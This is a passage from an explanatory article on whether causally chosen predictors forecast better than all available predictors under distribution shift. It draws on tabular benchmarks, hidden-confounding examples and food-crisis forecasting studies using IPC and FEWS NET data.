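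The PC algorithm found causes in 4 of 14 tasks, and a version that allows for unmeasured causes found them in one. For diabetes, both chose only high blood pressure. For unemployment, the PC algorithm and invariant causal prediction both chose whether the person had worked recently, which is either an effect of losing a job or nearly the same as the outcome. The predictors the algorithms chose always did worse than the arguably causal list. These tables also lack the time order that rules out some symptoms as predictors in forecasting.

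### Why the extra predictors helped

In theory, the relation between predictors and outcome is guaranteed to be stable only when a model contains all the direct causes of the outcome. The hand-made lists probably left out many of them. The causal list for income contains age, sex, race and place of birth. Occupation and hours worked are only on the longer list, because people with other sources of income may choose different work. A model without them omits most of what determines pay, and its errors change when the mix of occupations differs in New England.

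Other predictors can partly fill these gaps by acting as proxies for unmeasured variables. Nastl and Hardt removed the non-causal predictors one at a time and looked for drops in accuracy in the new group. Removing the survey year, marital status or insurance through an employer made predictions of income less accurate, and removing the state in which the person lived did the same for high blood pressure. None of these predictors has to cause the outcome to improve the forecast. The state, for instance, is a rough guide to living standards.

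In the earlier example with one cause and one symptom, the way people report the symptom has to change a lot before a model predicts better without it. Nastl and Hardt confirmed this with simulated data, training on 1,000 cases and testing on 1,000 with shifts of increasing size. Using every predictor was best except when only the symptoms shifted and the shift was strong.

They add that causal effects often differ between places. Smaller classes improved learning in Tennessee but did much less in California. A model that learned the effect in one state would be wrong in the other, even though class size affects learning in both.

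Nastl and Hardt also suggest a simple condition under which using every predictor should do better. Suppose the same combinations of predictor values occur in two groups, but in different proportions. If people with the same combination have the outcome equally often in both groups, the best prediction rule for one group is also the best for the other. The right strategy is then to learn the best rule from all the predictors, and knowing which ones are causes adds nothing. Adding predictors can make this condition more plausible, because people who match on all of them are then more alike.

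### A hidden cause that shifts

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) offer hidden confounding as a more specific explanation. A hidden confounder is an unmeasured variable that affects both a predictor and the outcome. When it shifts, the relation between the measured causes and the outcome shifts too, so choosing predictors by cause no longer guarantees a stable relation.

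Suppose insecurity, which no dataset records, raises both food prices and hunger, and prices also raise hunger directly. Let insecurity be U, prices X = U + v, and hunger Y = X + U + e. Radio reports of roadblocks provide a proxy for insecurity, P = U + w, but have no effect on hunger. U, v, e and w are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1 in the training data. In the new region, average insecurity is higher by m.

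The direct effect of prices on hunger is 1, so a forecaster who knew this effect but nothing about insecurity would forecast X. A regression on prices alone gives prices a weight of 1.5, because high prices are also a sign of insecurity. A regression on prices and radio reports forecasts X + (X + P)/3. The table shows the average squared error of each forecast, assuming unlimited training data.

| Rise in average insecurity (m) | True effect of prices | Regression on prices | Regression on prices and reports |
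|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.75 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 11.00 | 3.75 | 2.33 |

The forecast that uses the true causal effect is the worst in every row, and the one with the non-causal proxy is the best. The proxy's advantage grows with the shift, but that advantage depends on the reports continuing to reflect insecurity in the same way. If the stations close, the proxy becomes a source of error, like the symptom whose reporting changes.

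Reddy and colleagues give a more extreme example. The outcome rises with a predictor inside every region, but a regression on the pooled data estimates a negative slope, because the hidden variable differs so much between regions. Invariant risk minimization and two similar methods also get the direction wrong. Adding summary statistics of the predictor for each region, such as its average and spread, recovers the right direction, and adding a proxy for the hidden variable reduces the error further. A forecaster can compute both for a new region without knowing any outcomes there.

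They conclude that a model must learn both stable relations and ones specific to each environment to forecast well under such shifts. They also report that hidden confounding is common in real benchmark tables, and that models which learn more environment-specific relations tend to be more accurate in new groups. This correlation across models supports the explanation but does not show that hidden confounding determined the result in each of the 16 tasks.

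### How far the result reaches

The 16 tasks test whether causes have a more stable relation with the outcome than other predictors do. They hardly test whether a shorter list of predictors prevents overfitting, because almost none of them is short of data. The smallest, on voting, has 8,280 rows and 54 predictors. Even with only 4,000 rows for training, by the formula for linear regression, estimating 54 weights would add error equal to about 1.4 percent of the noise. With 40 independent cases and 20 predictors, the added error would be 105 percent of the noise.

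The two intensive-care tasks come closest to a scarcity of data, with 7,491 predictors and fewer than three training patients per predictor. The full list still did at least as well as the lists of 5 and 1,445 predictors, which shows that modern methods can handle thousands of mostly weak predictors. But the patients were separate cases and about one in ten died, so the models had many separate deaths to learn from, whereas a table of famines has about six separate events.

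The evidence on the claim about stability is also weaker than the millions of rows suggest. Each task has one held-out group or set of groups, so there are only 16 tests of moving to a new population, and some of them use the same survey. The margins of error in Nastl and Hardt account for chance in which people were sampled, but not in which group was held out. Still, 16 results in the same direction are hard to attribute to luck.

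A hunger forecast differs from these tasks in two other ways. An agency always forecasts a later period, when surveys, policies and wars may have changed, but none of the 16 splits separates earlier years from later ones. Most of the tasks also predict a person's present condition from other facts recorded at about the same time, when symptoms are most informative. Symptoms are less informative three or six months before the outcome.

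Nastl and Hardt themselves name two cases in which causal reasoning may help, and both resemble problems in humanitarian forecasting. In data on pneumonia patients, those with asthma were less likely to die because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A model trained on those records could lead doctors to treat such patients at home. Similarly, when aid prevents hunger in the districts most at risk, a model can underestimate the risk there.

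In the other case, researchers trained models on hospital records from 2001 and 2002, and the forecasts became much worse after the hospital changed its computer system in 2008. The models kept most of their accuracy when the researchers grouped the raw measurements into clinical concepts, such as all the readings of one vital sign. This grouping is a form of semantic selection, and it protected the forecasts against the change in how data were recorded.

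### Forecasting food crises with everything available

Machefer and colleagues, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and partner institutions, ran the broadest test on food crises so far. Their predictors cover 80 countries, but the official classifications cover fewer. Their data include IPC phases for 49 countries from 2017, counting the West African version of the scale, and FEWS NET phases for 28 countries from 2011. They trained separate models for the two systems.

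They compared logistic regression, a single decision tree, a random forest, two forms of gradient boosting and TabPFN v2. They used nested validation in time order, testing on four-month windows and choosing the settings on three more four-month windows inside each training period. In those inner rounds, they ranked the 83 candidate predictors by their relation to the outcome, penalizing overlap with those already chosen, and decided whether to keep 20, 30, 40 or 50.

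The selection was therefore based on predictive value rather than cause, and the held-out months did not influence it. A small leak remained because the team filled gaps in the food price series using later months as well as earlier ones, but they expect the effect to be minor.

The table shows forecasts of phase 3 or worse three months ahead, only for districts whose status changed at some point. A lower Brier score is better.

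| Outcome | Forecast | Precision-recall area | Brier score | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPC | TabPFN | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| IPC | Gradient boosting | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| IPC | Last known status | 0.53 (no skill) | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| FEWS NET | TabPFN | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| FEWS NET | Gradient boosting | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| FEWS NET | Last known status | 0.39 (no skill) | 0.20 | 0.74 |

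TabPFN had the best area under the precision-recall curve and the best Brier score under both systems. Its lead over gradient boosting was statistically significant in a direct comparison, but not after correcting for tests of several models. Under FEWS NET, the persistence baseline had the highest F1 score, even in districts where it necessarily misses every change.

The Brier scores also favour the models, as Machefer and colleagues point out, because the persistence baseline predicts only yes or no. Replacing those predictions with probabilities removes most of this advantage. The baseline is wrong 26 percent of the time in the IPC districts, so it could assign a 74 percent chance that the status stays the same. If the error rate held in later months, its Brier score would be at most 0.26 × 0.74, or 0.19. The equivalent for FEWS NET is 0.16. TabPFN still beats the adjusted baseline, by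 0.03 under the IPC and 0.02 under FEWS NET. Gradient boosting barely beats it under the IPC and does worse under FEWS NET.

Scores also depended heavily on how common crises were in a country. Under the IPC, 9 percent of Nigeria's more than 11,000 test rows were crises, and the area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.43. In Haiti, where almost every row was a crisis, it was 1.00.

The models relied less on the last known status than the persistence baseline might suggest. When the team left it out and trained on the larger table, which includes rows with some missing values, no score fell by more than 7 points. The other predictors, which include survey measures of how households cope with a lack of food, evidently carry much of the same information. A model can therefore still be useful where officials have stopped publishing classifications.

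### Useful for forecasting, or a cause of hunger

Machefer and colleagues estimated the causal effects of shocks, which are months in which a predictor was at least one standard deviation worse than the district's own average. They found an effect on crises three months later for conflict events but did not find one for the food price level. They used a causal graph to decide what to hold fixed, which for food prices was conflict, weather and economic growth. They then combined a model of the chance of a shock with a model of the chance of a crisis with and without the shock. The combined estimate is right if either model is right, provided that nothing important is missing from the graph.

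The table compares these effects with the predictors' importance in the gradient-boosting forecasts, measured with SHAP. Effects are in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Predictor | Importance | Effect on IPC crises | Effect on FEWS NET crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food price level | 2.71 | 0.4 (−0.5 to 1.4) | Could not estimate |
| National risk index | 2.05 | Could not estimate | Could not estimate |
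| Low annual rainfall | 1.63 | 1.9 (0.6 to 3.2) | 0.6 (−0.3 to 1.3) |
| Sudden rise in food prices | 0.59 | 1.0 (0.1 to 1.8) | 0.3 (−0.4 to 0.9) |
| Dry soil | 0.41 | 2.2 (0.9 to 3.4) | 2.4 (1.6 to 3.2) |
| Conflict events (ACLED database) | 0.35 | 1.7 (0.8 to 2.6) | 2.1 (1.2 to 3.1) |
| Drought events | 0.24 | 2.4 (−0.1 to 4.8) | 4.6 (3.2 to 6.0) |
| Conflict events (UCDP database) | 0.16 | 4.9 (3.1 to 6.8) | 3.4 (2.3 to 4.7) |

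The two columns measure different things. A forecast mainly has to separate districts likely to be in crisis from those that are not, and the price level and the risk index do this well because they differ greatly between districts. The causal estimate uses only changes over time within a district.

A real effect may also barely improve forecasts. Suppose heavy fighting occurs in a tenth of district-months and raises the chance of crisis by 4.9 percentage points each time. Knowing about it lowers the Brier score by 0.049² × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 0.0002, from about 0.16. The gain would be larger if the effect were concentrated in a few places, but a small average effect of a rare event cannot change many forecasts by much.

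The causal estimates are less certain than the confidence intervals suggest. Under the IPC, an unmeasured factor that made both the shock and the crisis about 1.2 to 1.4 times as likely could explain the effects. The evidence that the food price level has no effect is also weak. For 89 percent of the rows, there were too few comparable months with and without a shock, and the interval reaches 1.4 points, more than the estimated effect of a sudden price rise.

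Selecting predictors by these estimates would also give a different list for each outcome. Six have significant effects under the IPC and five under FEWS NET, but only four are on both lists: dry soil, unusual temperatures and the two counts of conflict events.

Machefer and colleagues never trained a forecast on causal predictors alone, so their scores do not show how much accuracy this would lose, or whether the forecast would hold up better in a new kind of crisis. They have published their data and code, so others could test this. The test would have to re-estimate the causal effects within each training period, because the published estimates use months that the forecasts are tested on. It should also include a forecast trained on the same number of predictors chosen by predictive value, as the first hurricane and typhoon studies did.

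### When no short list stands out

Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, used six datasets from macroeconomics, microeconomics and finance to study whether data can identify a short list of predictors. One dataset relates economic growth in 90 countries to 60 characteristics. In its shortage of cases, it is closer to humanitarian forecasting than any of the 16 tasks are. Their model learns from the data what share of predictors to give any weight and how strongly to shrink their weights, so it can favour a few strong predictors or many weak ones.

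In most of the datasets, no single short list of predictors stood out, and the data were compatible with a wide range of models. Many of these models included many predictors, with weights shrunk strongly toward zero. The paper calls the belief that a few predictors matter an "illusion of sparsity", because methods such as the lasso return a short list whether or not the data support one.

Correlated predictors are one reason using every predictor did better. Suppose the outcome depends on maize prices with an effect of 0.5, the noise has a variance of 1, and sorghum prices have a 0.95 correlation with maize prices. Using sorghum in place of maize raises the forecast error by only 2.4 percent. A partial correlation test would typically need about 160 independent cases to show that maize is the one that matters. With 40 cases, the test chooses between them mostly by chance, but the choice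 hardly affects the forecast while the two prices move together.

Fava and Lopes replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity* (2021). When they changed the model's assumption about how the non-zero weights are distributed, the number of predictors the model favoured also changed, so the original result may partly reflect that assumption. Their objection is about how many predictors matter, and it does not make it easier to tell which ones do.

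If many predictors each carry a little information, shrinking all their weights should forecast better than using any short list of predictors, causal or not. In the earlier example of 20 weak effects, shrinkage beat both dropping all the predictors and keeping them all unshrunken. However, choosing the penalty requires enough independent cases, while an expert can write a short list without any.
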